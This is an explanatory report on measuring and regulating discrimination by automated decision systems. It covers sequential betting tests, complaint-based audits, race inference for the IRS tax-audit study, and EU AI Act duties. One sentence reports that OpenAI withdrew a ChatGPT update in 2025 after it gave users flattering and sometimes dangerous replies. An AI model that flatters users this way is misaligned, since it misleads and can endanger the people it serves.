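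*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) distinguishes a monitor that is very likely to be right at any given step from one that is very likely to be right at every step of the whole run. A regulator who watches a system continuously needs the guarantee for the whole run, which weekly tests at the 5 per cent level don't provide because that error rate applies to each test separately.

### Testing by betting

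*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) applies sequential analysis to fairness audits. Sequential analysis is a branch of statistics, dating back to the 1940s, that deals with data that arrive bit by bit. In the paper's method, an imaginary sceptic bets that the system is unfair. If she wins a lot of money, the system is probably unfair.

In a simple version, the office takes one person from group A and one from group B at a time. Count a flag as 1 and no flag as 0, and let *D* be B's flag minus A's flag. *D* is 1 if the system flags only the person from B, −1 if it flags only the person from A, and 0 if it treats both alike. The sceptic starts with wealth of 1, and each pair multiplies her wealth by

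$$1 + bD$$

where *b* is the share of her wealth that she stakes on B being flagged more often. If *b* is 0.19, her wealth grows by 19 per cent when *D* is 1, shrinks by 19 per cent when *D* is −1, and otherwise stays the same. The office raises an alarm when it reaches 20.

Raising an alarm only when the sceptic's wealth reaches 20 keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5 per cent. If the system flags both groups at the same rate, *D* is as likely to be 1 as −1, so her expected wealth stays at 1 however long she plays. If 1,000 offices with even-handed systems each run the test and stop if their wealth reaches 20, their combined wealth stays at 1,000 on average. No office's wealth can fall below zero, so on average at most 50 offices, or 5 per cent, can reach 20, because 50 times 20 is 1,000. This limit holds whether they check every hour or once a year. Chugg and colleagues use a general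 form of this argument, Ville's inequality, in which an alarm at 1/α keeps the false alarm rate at or below α.

Now suppose the system flags 14 per cent of B and 10 per cent of A. *D* is 1 in 0.14 × 0.90 = 12.6 per cent of pairs and −1 in 0.86 × 0.10 = 8.6 per cent. Because wealth multiplies, its growth is easiest to follow in logarithms. The average number of pairs before an alarm is the logarithm of 20 divided by the average growth per pair:

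$$\frac{\ln 20}{0.126 \ln 1.19 + 0.086 \ln 0.81} \approx \frac{3.00}{0.0038} \approx 790$$

At 200 pairs a week, that takes about four weeks on average, but the time varies widely by chance. About half of runs would raise the alarm within roughly three weeks, and one in ten would take more than eight.

The wait also depends on the size of the gap, the size of the bet and when the gap appears. The table shows average waits calculated in the same way.

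| Situation | Pairs needed | Weeks at 200 pairs a week |
|---|---|---|
| 14 and 10 per cent, *b* = 0.19 | 790 | 4 |
| The same gap, watching for bias in either direction | 970 | 5 |
| The same gap, when the office tolerates a gap of 2 points | 3,100 | 16 |
| 12 and 10 per cent, with a bet of 0.10 to suit | 2,900 | 15 |
| 12 and 10 per cent, with the bet still at 0.19 | 12,300 | 61 |
| 14 and 10 per cent, but only after 26 weeks at 10 per cent each, *b* = 0.19 | 5,300 from the change | 27 |

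The last two rows show the weakness of a fixed bet. A stake of 0.19 suits a gap of four points but is too large for a gap of two, so losses nearly cancel gains. With the same stake, the sceptic loses almost all her money during half a year of even-handed decisions and has to win it back before she can raise an alarm. An office could restart the test every few months, but each restart adds a new 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

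Chugg and colleagues avoid this by starting the bet at zero and updating it after every pair, using a formula based on the results so far. The bet stays small while the groups look alike and grows when a gap opens. It can also turn negative, which means betting that A is flagged more often. In Amsterdam the bias reversed between the test and the pilot, and a monitor that checked only for harm to non-Dutch applicants would have missed the new problem. With fixed bets, an office can also detect bias in either direction by splitting the money between two sceptics who bet in opposite directions, as in the second row.

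If a law or policy permits small gaps, the office subtracts the tolerated gap from *D* before each bet, so that the sceptic profits only if the real gap is larger. The test takes longer when the real gap is closer to the limit.

The 5 per cent cap holds only if the sceptic fixes each bet before she sees the pair. If she could choose afterwards, she would bet on B whenever *D* was 1 and on A whenever it was −1, and she would make money even from a fair system. For the same reason, staff can't choose which people to pair once they know who was flagged. Each pair must also be a fresh draw. If the same claimant enters the data every week and the system flags her every time, the sceptic can predict the result and profit from it.

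The pairs must also be comparable. If people in group B more often claim a complicated benefit that produces more mistakes, the alarm will go off even if the system treats similar claims the same way. The office can pair people who claim the same benefit in the same month, but somebody has to decide which characteristics to match on, because the betting method doesn't determine them. Matching on income, for example, would hide any discrimination that works through income.

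Chugg and colleagues tested their betting method on data about credit defaults, incomes in the US census and health insurance. They compared it with a standard test that shuffles the group labels to see how often chance alone produces as large a gap. Repeating the standard test without correction sometimes found real unfairness sooner, but only at settings where it raised false alarms around half the time or more. A corrected version, which halved the allowed error with each new batch of data, was slower than the betting method.

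In another experiment, a fair model was replaced with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test's false alarm rate stayed within its guaranteed limit, while even the corrected standard test sometimes exceeded its intended maximum of 10 per cent. These experiments compared how often the models were right about people in each group, using datasets that contained everyone's outcome. An office with outcomes for only some people could not make that comparison without random checks.

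A betting test can't show that a system is fair, because if it raises no alarm, the gap may be zero or just too small to detect so far. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a test that can also find a system compliant, meaning that its gap is within a tolerance of five points. After each case, the test compares how well the data are explained by a gap within that tolerance and by a larger one, using the best explanation of each kind. The auditor reports a violation if the larger gap fits 16 times better, and compliance if the gap within the tolerance fits nearly five times better. If neither happens within 4,000 cases, the result is inconclusive.

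The test was run 20 times on each of several models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. When the selection rates for men and women differed by 17 percentage points, the auditor needed about 200 cases on average. When they differed by nine points, the average was about 2,400. That fell to about 700 when the auditor could see the raw scores behind the decisions, although the test then measured a gap in scores instead of decisions.

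Gaps close to the limit were much harder to judge. For two models whose true positive rates differed by about eight points between men and women, the audit ended without an answer in 70 per cent of runs for one and 80 per cent for the other. Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim exact error rates for their method, but any test has this difficulty near the limit. A regulator who sets a limit of five points can expect some systems to neither pass nor fail.

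The betting approach also works for software updates. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) gives each prompt to an old and a new model, scores both answers, and bets on the difference between the scores, allowing for small changes. A benefits office could likewise run each new application through both versions of its fraud model before retiring the old one.

### Turning complaints into evidence

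All these methods need system data, which organisations often refuse to release. Complaints, however, come from the people affected. A single complaint proves little, but many can show a pattern even if nobody who complains suspects discrimination.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal way to find such patterns. People affected by one system report bad experiences with it, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain results lead to action. The administrator can be the company that runs the system, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind for AI in mainstream use. The AI Incident Database differs because it mostly collects news about many systems.

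Two American complaint systems show why combining reports matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to reply. The customer may get an answer, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has come from patterns in the complaints, although academics have found worrying ones. In contrast, staff at the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two federal health agencies run, look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and then investigate.

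Social media sometimes serves the same purpose informally. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT about a week after users began posting examples of its flattering and sometimes dangerous replies. But those replies affected users of all kinds and made entertaining posts. News of a refused loan does not spread that way, and a fault that affects only a small group may never attract attention.

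*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test that compares a group's share of the reports of problems with a system to its share of the people the system affects. If Black women make up 10 per cent of a bank's loan applicants but 20 per cent of the people who report problems, they are overrepresented by a factor of two.

The factor reflects both how often the group suffers harm and how readily its members report it. Write ρ for the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed, and ρ<sub>G</sub> for the same ratio within the group. Then

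$$\frac{\text{share of reports}}{\text{share of population}} = \text{relative risk} \times \frac{\rho_G}{\rho}$$

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Suppose the test shows that a group is overrepresented by a factor of at least 1.75, and that no group reports more than 1.25 times as readily as average. The group's relative risk is then at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, so its members suffer harm at least 40 per cent more often than average.

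The 2025 paper presents several ways to run this test as reports arrive, including one based on betting. The administrator opens an account for each group, which grows when a report comes from that group and shrinks a little when a report comes from anyone else. Testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely, so the balance needed to raise an alarm increases with the number of groups. With 29 groups and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, an account has to reach 290, compared with 10 for a single group.

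Dai and colleagues first applied this to real VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination in 2021. They divided people by sex and age and looked for any group with more than twice its expected share of reports. They had to assume that vaccinated men and women had the same age distribution to estimate each group's share of vaccinated people, because the official figures gave age and sex separately.

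The betting test identified men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, which VAERS had received by 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, received by 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the highest risk. The researchers had the benefit of hindsight, since they knew to look at myocarditis. They suggest that the accounts of individual cases doctors published in early 2021 could have prompted someone to run the test at the time.

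The second experiment is closer to discrimination by decision systems, but its complaints are simulated. Dai and colleagues used records of 2019 mortgage applications at three large American lenders. Journalists at The Markup had earlier used these records to show racial disparities in approvals. Dai and colleagues counted a refusal as harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. They defined 115 groups by combining race, sex and age.

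Since no real complaints existed, the researchers invented three complaint patterns. In the first, the most helpful, 90 per cent of refused applicants with healthy finances complain, but 10 per cent of those with the worst finances do. In the second, everyone refused complains. The third reverses the first, so most complaints come from people the lender had a financial reason to refuse. The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test raised its first alarm, followed in brackets by the true relative risk of the group it identified.

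| Overrepresentation tested for | Healthy applicants complain most | Everyone refused complains | Healthy applicants complain least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 times | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 times | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 times | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

In every case the test identified groups whose risk of harm was well above average, even when most complaints were misleading. This is better than the theory guarantees. Under the third pattern, at least one group filed 2.7 times as many reports per harmed person as the average, so overrepresentation of 1.2 could correspond to a relative risk of only 1.2/2.7 = 0.44, which means less harm than average. The test probably did well because the groups that these lenders refused most often overall were also refused most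 often when their finances were healthy. This may not be true of other systems. A faster but less rigorous version of the test, looking for overrepresentation of 1.6 under the third pattern, identified groups with an average relative risk of only 1.05.

### Unequal and false reporting

The weakness is that some groups complain more readily than others. The 2025 paper handles this by assuming a limit on the difference and building it into the test. To detect harm 20 per cent above average when a group may report up to 1.5 times as readily as others, the administrator tests for overrepresentation by a factor of 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a lower threshold and raising it, which their method permits without extra false alarms. As the table shows, moving from 1.2 to 1.8 increases the number of reports needed from hundreds to thousands.

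This protects people from false alarms, but it doesn't help a group whose members rarely complain. If a system harms members of a group twice as often as average but they are half as likely to report it, their share of the complaints will match their share of the population. This could easily happen with recent immigrants who fear drawing attention to themselves. Patients like those the American health-care algorithm passed over may not report anything at all, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system is fair.

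The administrator can't tell from the reports alone how readily each group reports. The 2026 paper suggests checking some reports against other information, and cites statistical research that estimates how much different groups under-report. It also acknowledges that many people won't take part if reporting is tedious or they don't know about the scheme. One of its suggestions is to offer a way to report at the end of every interaction with the system.

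Organised false reporting is harder to deal with. The 2026 paper calls attempts to game the reports a serious concern and mentions review bombing, in which crowds flood a website with hostile reviews. It doesn't take many people to distort the results. Suppose a scheme has received 1,000 honest reports, 100 of them from a group that makes up 10 per cent of applicants. Adding 91 false reports attributed to the group would raise its share to 17.5 per cent. A company could also hide a real problem. If the group had filed 175 of the 1,000 reports, 750 invented complaints attributed to people outside the group would lower its share to 10 per cent. The cap on false alarms offers no protection, because it holds only if nobody is manipulating the reports.

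Dai and colleagues reply that only a working scheme can show how serious the problem would be, and that its designers can choose forms and incentives that encourage honest reports. That is reasonable for a proposal, but it leaves the problem unsolved. Decision systems have a partial defence that chatbots lack, because each complaint concerns a decision that somebody has on record. The administrator could require a case number and accept one report for each decision. Outsiders would need the organisation's help to verify the numbers, and the organisation may not want to give it.

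A false alarm wastes some staff time if it leads only to an inquiry. But if an alarm automatically suspended the system, fewer than a hundred people could shut down a benefits office's fraud checks.

The 2026 paper also raises concerns about who would run such a scheme. A company that collects complaints about its own product can fix the fault quickly, but it can also keep the results to itself. Outside bodies are more independent, but many depend on grants and close when the money runs out. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, gathered reports from YouTube users and found that the site's recommendations were most likely to lead people who didn't speak English to videos they regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result.

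## How can discrimination be measured when race or origin is not recorded?

An auditor can ask people about their origin, have a statistics office match them to records it already holds, infer their group from names and addresses, or submit test applications that differ in one attribute. All four methods have errors, but researchers used inference to show that the US tax agency, which had never asked anyone's race, audited Black taxpayers about three to five times as often as other taxpayers.

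### Why the information is missing

Many organisations never record people's race or origin. The American insurer Allstate, which customers sued for allegedly charging racially discriminatory premiums, kept no record of its policyholders' race, so when it settled in 2007, nobody could notify the people who might have had a claim. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) found the same problem in several of the 15 American cases it studied. US law forbids lenders to consider race in credit decisions, so most do not ask about it. Mortgage lenders are an exception because they have to report data on their applicants. New York City's compulsory hiring audits also suffer from missing data on race and sex.

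In Europe, the GDPR restricts the use of data on racial or ethnic origin. Several of the Swedish agencies that the National Audit Office examined were unsure what the regulation allowed.

Leaving race out of a model does not prevent discrimination, because a postcode or family structure can act as a proxy for race. It can also make discrimination harder to find. A benefits office that deletes every record of origin can no longer calculate an impact ratio between groups, even if its model still treats them differently.

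### Asking people, or matching them to existing records

A survey is the most direct method, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose an office's system flags 200 of 1,000 minority applicants and 900 of 9,000 others, which gives flag rates of 20 and 10 per cent. The office sends everyone a survey about their origin. Only a quarter of the flagged minority applicants reply, because they distrust the office, compared with half of every other group. The replies will include 50 flagged and 400 unflagged minority applicants, a flag rate of 11 per cent. The rate for the others is still 10 per cent, so the gap has almost disappeared.

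Asking on the application form avoids this problem, since nobody has been flagged yet. But applicants may fear that their answers will count against them, so the office has to keep the answers from caseworkers and the model. Answers can also arrive late. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied*, Gosciak, Balagopalan and colleagues found that delays in reporting race and ethnicity can distort assessments of health disparities. Decision-makers then have to choose between a quick estimate and an accurate one.

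A national statistics office may already have records of where people or their parents were born. The benefits office can send it a list of applicants that shows whom the system flagged. The statistics office matches the list to its records in a secure environment, counts the flags in each group and returns only the totals, so the benefits office does not learn any individual's origin. Auditors of the Dutch student grant checks obtained figures this way.

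Matching fails for some people, and recent immigrants and people who move often may be the hardest to match. The official categories may also miss the relevant group. For example, a register of birthplaces won't show that a citizen is Black if their family has lived in the country for generations.

Even totals can reveal personal information. If the statistics office reports 12 flags among 40 people from a group, then 13 among 41 after the benefits office adds one applicant to the list, the benefits office knows that applicant's origin. Statistics offices can prevent this by withholding or rounding small totals, but that makes discrimination against small groups difficult to measure.

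Linkage also needs legal permission. American researchers have linked tax data to census records on race for other purposes. But *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) explains that legal and institutional constraints prevented this linkage for its study of audits.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

American researchers often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) to estimate how likely a person is to belong to a given racial or ethnic group. It starts with the group's share of the population, then adjusts that figure using the person's surname and neighbourhood. According to Chien and colleagues, Meta agreed to use a version with extra privacy protection when it settled a federal case about housing adverts on Facebook.

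Write *B* for belonging to the group, *N* for not belonging to it, *S* for the surname and *G* for the neighbourhood. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(B \mid S,G) = \frac{P(S \mid B)\,P(G \mid B)\,P(B)}{P(S \mid B)\,P(G \mid B)\,P(B) + P(S \mid N)\,P(G \mid N)\,P(N)}$$

Suppose 12 per cent of the population is Black. A certain surname belongs to 0.3 per cent of Black people and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. A certain neighbourhood is home to 0.04 per cent of Black people and 0.01 per cent of everyone else. Knowing that someone has the surname raises the probability that they are Black from 12 to 29 per cent. Knowing that they also live in the neighbourhood raises it to 62 per cent.

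The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each racial group, which is often untrue because relatives tend to live near each other. If everyone with that surname in the neighbourhood belongs to one white family, the formula still gives each of them a 62 per cent chance of being Black. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a proposed improvement that uses voter files to count how often each surname occurs in each place.

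First names add useful information, especially for identifying Black Americans, but they do not remove the errors. *Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation* (Derby, Dowd and Mortenson, 2025) checked the version with first names against recorded race and found that it overstated the probability that non-White people were White. It therefore understated the differences between White and non-White taxpayers in a tax credit for low-paid workers.

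### Why assigning people to the likeliest group gives the wrong gap

Counting everyone whose probability of belonging to a group is above 50 per cent as a member can make the gap between groups look too small or too large.

Suppose 10,000 people, each belonging to group A or group B, apply for a benefit. Based on their names and addresses, 1,000 of them each have an 80 per cent chance of belonging to group B, and the other 9,000 each have a 10 per cent chance. If these probabilities are right, group B has 1,700 members, with 800 among the 1,000 and 900 among the 9,000. Assigning everyone to their more likely group therefore puts those 900 people, more than half of group B, in group A.

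Two common methods use the probabilities themselves. Weighting counts an applicant with a 0.8 probability of being in B as 0.8 of a person in B and 0.2 of a person in A. Regression fits a straight line to the flag rates at different probabilities, then uses it to estimate the rates at 0 and 100 per cent. The table shows each method's estimate of the gap in flag rates, in percentage points, in three situations.

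| What affects the chance of a flag | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighting | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group only: 20 per cent for B, 10 per cent for A | 10.0 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 10.0 |
| Name and address only: 20 per cent for likely applicants, 10 per cent for the rest | 4.5 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 14.3 |
| Both: 10 per cent, plus 5 points for being in B and 5 for being a likely applicant | 7.2 | 8.5 | 3.8 | 12.1 |

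In the first row, the likeliest-group method understates the gap because it mixes the two groups together. In the second, its estimate is more than double the true gap, because living in certain neighbourhoods gets people from both groups flagged and the method attributes the whole effect to group B.

Weighting misses any difference between members of A and B who have the same probability. Regression counts the effects of names and neighbourhoods as effects of group membership. In the third row, the weighting estimate is therefore too low and the regression estimate too high. Elzayn and colleagues proved that weighting gives a lower bound on the true gap and regression an upper bound when two conditions hold on average. Among people with the same probability, members of B must be flagged at least as often as others. Within each group, people with higher probabilities must be flagged at least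 as often as those with lower ones.

The usual margins of error are also misleading here because they leave out uncertainty in the model that infers race. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* points out this problem and proposes a method that accounts for that uncertainty as well.

### Paired tests

A paired test requires no data about real applicants. Testers submit two applications that are identical except for one attribute, such as a name that suggests a different ethnic origin, and compare the responses. Chien and colleagues list paired testing among the methods plaintiffs use to prove discrimination by algorithms.

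Suppose testers send 500 pairs of applications to an employer. The employer invites both applicants in 60 pairs, neither in 390, only the one with a majority name in 35, and only the one with a minority name in 15. The 450 pairs in which both applicants got the same answer don't show which name the employer prefers. If names made no difference, the other 50 pairs should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 35 to 15 would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

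If fake applications that differ only in the applicant's name get different results, this is strong evidence of direct discrimination, as long as the name signals only origin. A name may also signal class. Some research has found that Black Americans with more distinctively Black names have lower socioeconomic outcomes. Sending fake applications to a tax or benefits office may be unlawful. An auditor with access to the model can instead copy an old case, change one input and run the model on the copy.

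A paired test is poor at finding indirect discrimination. If a benefits model penalises people for moving often, two test applicants with the same number of moves will get the same score. The test will find no difference even if people in one group move twice as often and the system flags them more often as a result.

### Black taxpayers and US tax audits

Here an audit means a check of someone's tax return. In a study first released as a working paper in January 2023, Elzayn and colleagues examined about 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year and 780,000 audits of them. They also used nearly 72,000 audits from 2010 to 2014 of taxpayers the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had chosen at random, which gave them results for people the IRS would not normally have checked.

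The researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black using first names from mortgage applications, surnames from the 2010 census and the racial make-up of neighbourhoods of 600 to 3,000 people. All three were available for 73 per cent of returns, and the researchers used whatever they had for the rest. The average probability was 12.2 per cent, the same as the Black share of the population.

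They then calculated the gap by both weighting and regression. Weighting gave audit rates of 1.24 per cent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent for others, a ratio of 2.9. Regression gave a ratio of 4.7. The range of 2.9 to 4.7 depends on the two conditions for the estimates to bound the true gap, so it is not an ordinary margin of error.

The researchers tested these conditions in North Carolina, where voter registration records include self-reported race. Economists at the Treasury matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to these records in a separate, restricted environment. Both conditions held in the matched data, including when the researchers reweighted it to resemble the whole country. Results from six other states were similar. The upper limit is less certain for taxpayers who don't claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers, because the evidence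 for the second condition was too weak in that group.

Between 70 and 73 per cent of the disparity arose because the IRS audited Black EITC claimants more often than other claimants, at between 2.9 and 4.4 times the rate. Only about a fifth arose because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit and the IRS audits claimants more often than other taxpayers.

To find out why, the researchers used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing EITC claimants, keeping the total number of audits the same. The table shows the resulting audit rates, calculated by weighting.

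| How returns are chosen | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted overclaims of tax credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest actual overclaims of tax credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Highest predicted underreporting of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Highest actual underreporting of all kinds | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap reverses when the goal is to find all unpaid tax rather than only overclaimed credits. Black claimants more often claimed a child who did not qualify, which leads to large overclaims of credits. The largest sums of unpaid tax usually came from people who hid business income, and they were disproportionately not Black. The choice of target also mattered in the American health-care algorithm, which predicted costs instead of illness.

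The target does not fully explain the gap, which is larger than it would be if the IRS chose the highest actual overclaims. Errors in the IRS's predictions may explain some of the difference. For example, the birth records the IRS uses to check claims for children more often lack the father's details when the taxpayer is Black.

Changing the target would make audits more expensive, because auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370 on average, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the extra unpaid tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS would probably have to conduct fewer EITC audits at first.

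A paired test would probably have missed this disparity. The IRS selected most EITC audits automatically and without using race, so two identical returns should have had the same chance of an audit whatever the taxpayers' race.

### What the IRS did next

In a May 2023 letter to a senator, IRS Commissioner Danny Werfel said that the agency did not consider race when choosing returns to audit, but that the findings deeply concerned him. That September, Werfel (2023) told Congress that the agency's own work had confirmed the general findings. He said the IRS would conduct far fewer audits focused on tax credits and had already changed how its risk scores use information about where children live. He also promised to publish the results of two pilots of new selection methods.

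GAO's *Tax Enforcement*, a review by Congress's audit office, found in April 2024 that some of the risk scores had not changed since 2001. It also questioned the IRS's measure of success, which counted an audit as having found an error if the taxpayer did not reply. The IRS's own research suggested that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. A system that uses these results to plan new audits may learn to select people who don't answer letters instead of people who owe tax.

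The responsible IRS division started 86,521 EITC audits in the 2024 fiscal year, down from 183,607 in 2023, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax. This reduced the number of people affected but may not have made the selection fairer. If the IRS halved its audits of every group of claimants, it would still audit Black claimants about three times as often as others. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model in 2024 but had set no target for reducing the disparity. It had done a preliminary analysis of the model's effect by race but thought it too early to report the results. It agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

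Other researchers have repeated the measurement, but not for the new model. Elzayn and colleagues found similar gaps in four other tax years between 2010 and 2018, and cite a separate study that confirmed the disparity among residents of certain subsidised apartments. The Journal of Accountancy's *Research finds algorithms, unscrupulous preparers behind audit bias* reports that follow-up research at the IRS also reproduced the gap and found it fairly stable over time. Tom Hertz, the IRS researcher who presented that work, co-authored the original study, so the follow-up was not fully independent.

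Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the gap since the IRS changed its selection model. In a January 2026 letter released by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), ten senators asked what the agency had done about racial disparities during 2025. They also said the IRS had lost more than a quarter of its staff.

### Article 4a of the EU AI Act

European law now gives more organisations clear permission to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The AI Act originally gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that provision with Article 4a. Article 4a(1) covers the same providers, and Article 4a(2) extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

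The article applies to what EU law calls special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. Inferring someone's ethnic origin from a surname is probably covered too, because the result is information about origin. Under either paragraph, the processing must be strictly necessary and meet six further conditions.

| Condition | Likely effect on a bias check |
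|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | The organisation should first consider whether group totals from a statistics office would be enough |
| Technical limits on re-use, with up-to-date security such as pseudonyms | The data must stay out of the system that makes the decisions |
| Strict, documented control of access | Only named staff can see the data |
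| No transfer to other parties, or access by them | An outside auditor may have to work from results the organisation calculates |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The organisation may need new data to check whether the bias has returned |
| Written reasons why the processing was strictly necessary | A regulator can examine the decision later |

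The privacy objection to recording people's origins is that the data can leak or officials can use it for something else. After the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, people have good reason to distrust a government office that asks about their ethnic origin, even if it promises to use the answer only to detect bias.

The EU replies in the introductory text of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination. The EU therefore allows sensitive data to be processed for this purpose, but only exceptionally and under strict safeguards. This is a reasonable answer if the organisation actually keeps the data separate. The Dutch harm arose because staff could use nationality when choosing whom to check, which the limits on re-use should prevent. Linking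 the data through a statistics office offers better protection because the benefits office never holds the sensitive data.

Article 4a allows a benefits office that uses a system built by someone else to collect data on origin if it meets the conditions, but the article's second paragraph states that there is no obligation to look for bias. Most of the Swedish agencies had never used the data they already held to look for ethnic discrimination, and permission alone may not change that.

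## What does European Union law require when a system in use discriminates?

From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require an employer to stop using recruitment software that appears to discriminate. The Act also requires the software's provider to report serious cases to a regulator within 15 days, a duty that is formally in force already but probably binds nobody yet. Many existing systems will be exempt from both duties until 2030 or permanently. Until the duties apply, rejected applicants depend mostly on older equality and data protection law.

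### A recruitment system that rejects women

Suppose a retail chain buys software that scores CVs and forwards the highest-scoring ones to a recruiter. Over six months, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. The software forwards the CVs of 300 men and 180 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.18/0.30 = 0.6.

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. A provider can argue that its product poses no significant risk and falls outside the category, but it has to document that assessment before launch. Under Article 80, a regulator can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified the product to avoid the rules.

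The steps below describe how the Act will work once all of it applies. They are based on the text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

### What the employer has to do

Under Article 26, the chain must assign competent staff to oversee the software and must monitor it "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. The chain has to compare how often the software forwards men and women if the instructions require it. If they cover only crashes and processing times, the chain could argue that it has complied without making that comparison. Article 4a does not oblige the chain to look for bias either.

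If comparing the figures gives the chain reason to think that using the software as instructed may put fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use, even without proof of discrimination. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the AI Act on systems already on the market. This is a strong duty, but it gives a cautious employer a reason not to compare results for men and women, since an employer that never does so is less likely to find grounds for suspending use.

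The chain must keep the software's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. A small employer may need longer than that to detect discrimination. The betting test described earlier needed about 790 pairs of people on average to detect a gap between 14 and 10 per cent. An employer with 20 male and 20 female applicants a week would take about nine months to reach that number, and by then it could have deleted the first three months of logs.

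A public hospital using the same software would have a duty under Article 27 that a private retailer does not. Before first use, the hospital must assess the effect on fundamental rights, including which groups the software could harm and what the hospital will do if that happens. It must send the results to the regulator and update the assessment when something it covers changes.

### What the provider has to do

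The provider can learn from all its customers. Article 72 requires it to run a monitoring system for products already in use, based on a written plan. The Commission was originally due to specify by 2 February 2026 what these plans must contain. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, it will instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk duties begin. The template will be voluntary so that providers can fit their monitoring to their own organisation. But one provider may then plan to compare results by sex every month while another plans only to count customer complaints, and a regulator will have no binding list of contents against which to judge the weaker plan.

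If the discrimination is a "serious incident", Article 73 requires the provider to report it to the regulator in the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the software caused, or probably caused, the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer became aware of it. An employer that delays telling the provider may therefore leave it less time to report. For this reason, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* says that employers should tell the provider within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the employer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

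The limit falls to two days for a "widespread infringement", such as one company harming people's collective interests through the same unlawful practice in three member states at once. Software that rejects women for jobs across Europe might qualify, but it is unclear whether equal access to jobs counts as a collective interest. The draft's examples are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions.

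The provider must also investigate and correct the fault. Retraining the model immediately could destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Until the provider has informed the authorities, Article 73 therefore forbids any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance treats software updates to the parts involved, overwritten training data and modified log files as signs of such an alteration.

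This protection is limited. The provider has to inform the regulator but does not have to wait for permission to change the system, and the regulator has seven days to take measures. A provider that notifies the regulator and then retrains the model the same day therefore seems to comply. The rule applies only to providers, so it does not cover an employer that changes the cut-off score unless the employer has taken over the provider's duties. Investigators could still test the old version if the provider kept a copy, but Article 73 does not expressly require the provider to keep one.

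### How large does the discrimination have to be?

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident in four parts. Three cover death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. Part (c) covers "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", without the word "serious". Read literally, it includes unlawful discrimination against a single applicant.

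In its draft, the Commission interprets the reporting duty much more narrowly. Providers would have to report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights). The Commission argues that Article 73 is about serious incidents, and that without this limit, authorities would receive reports that call for no action.

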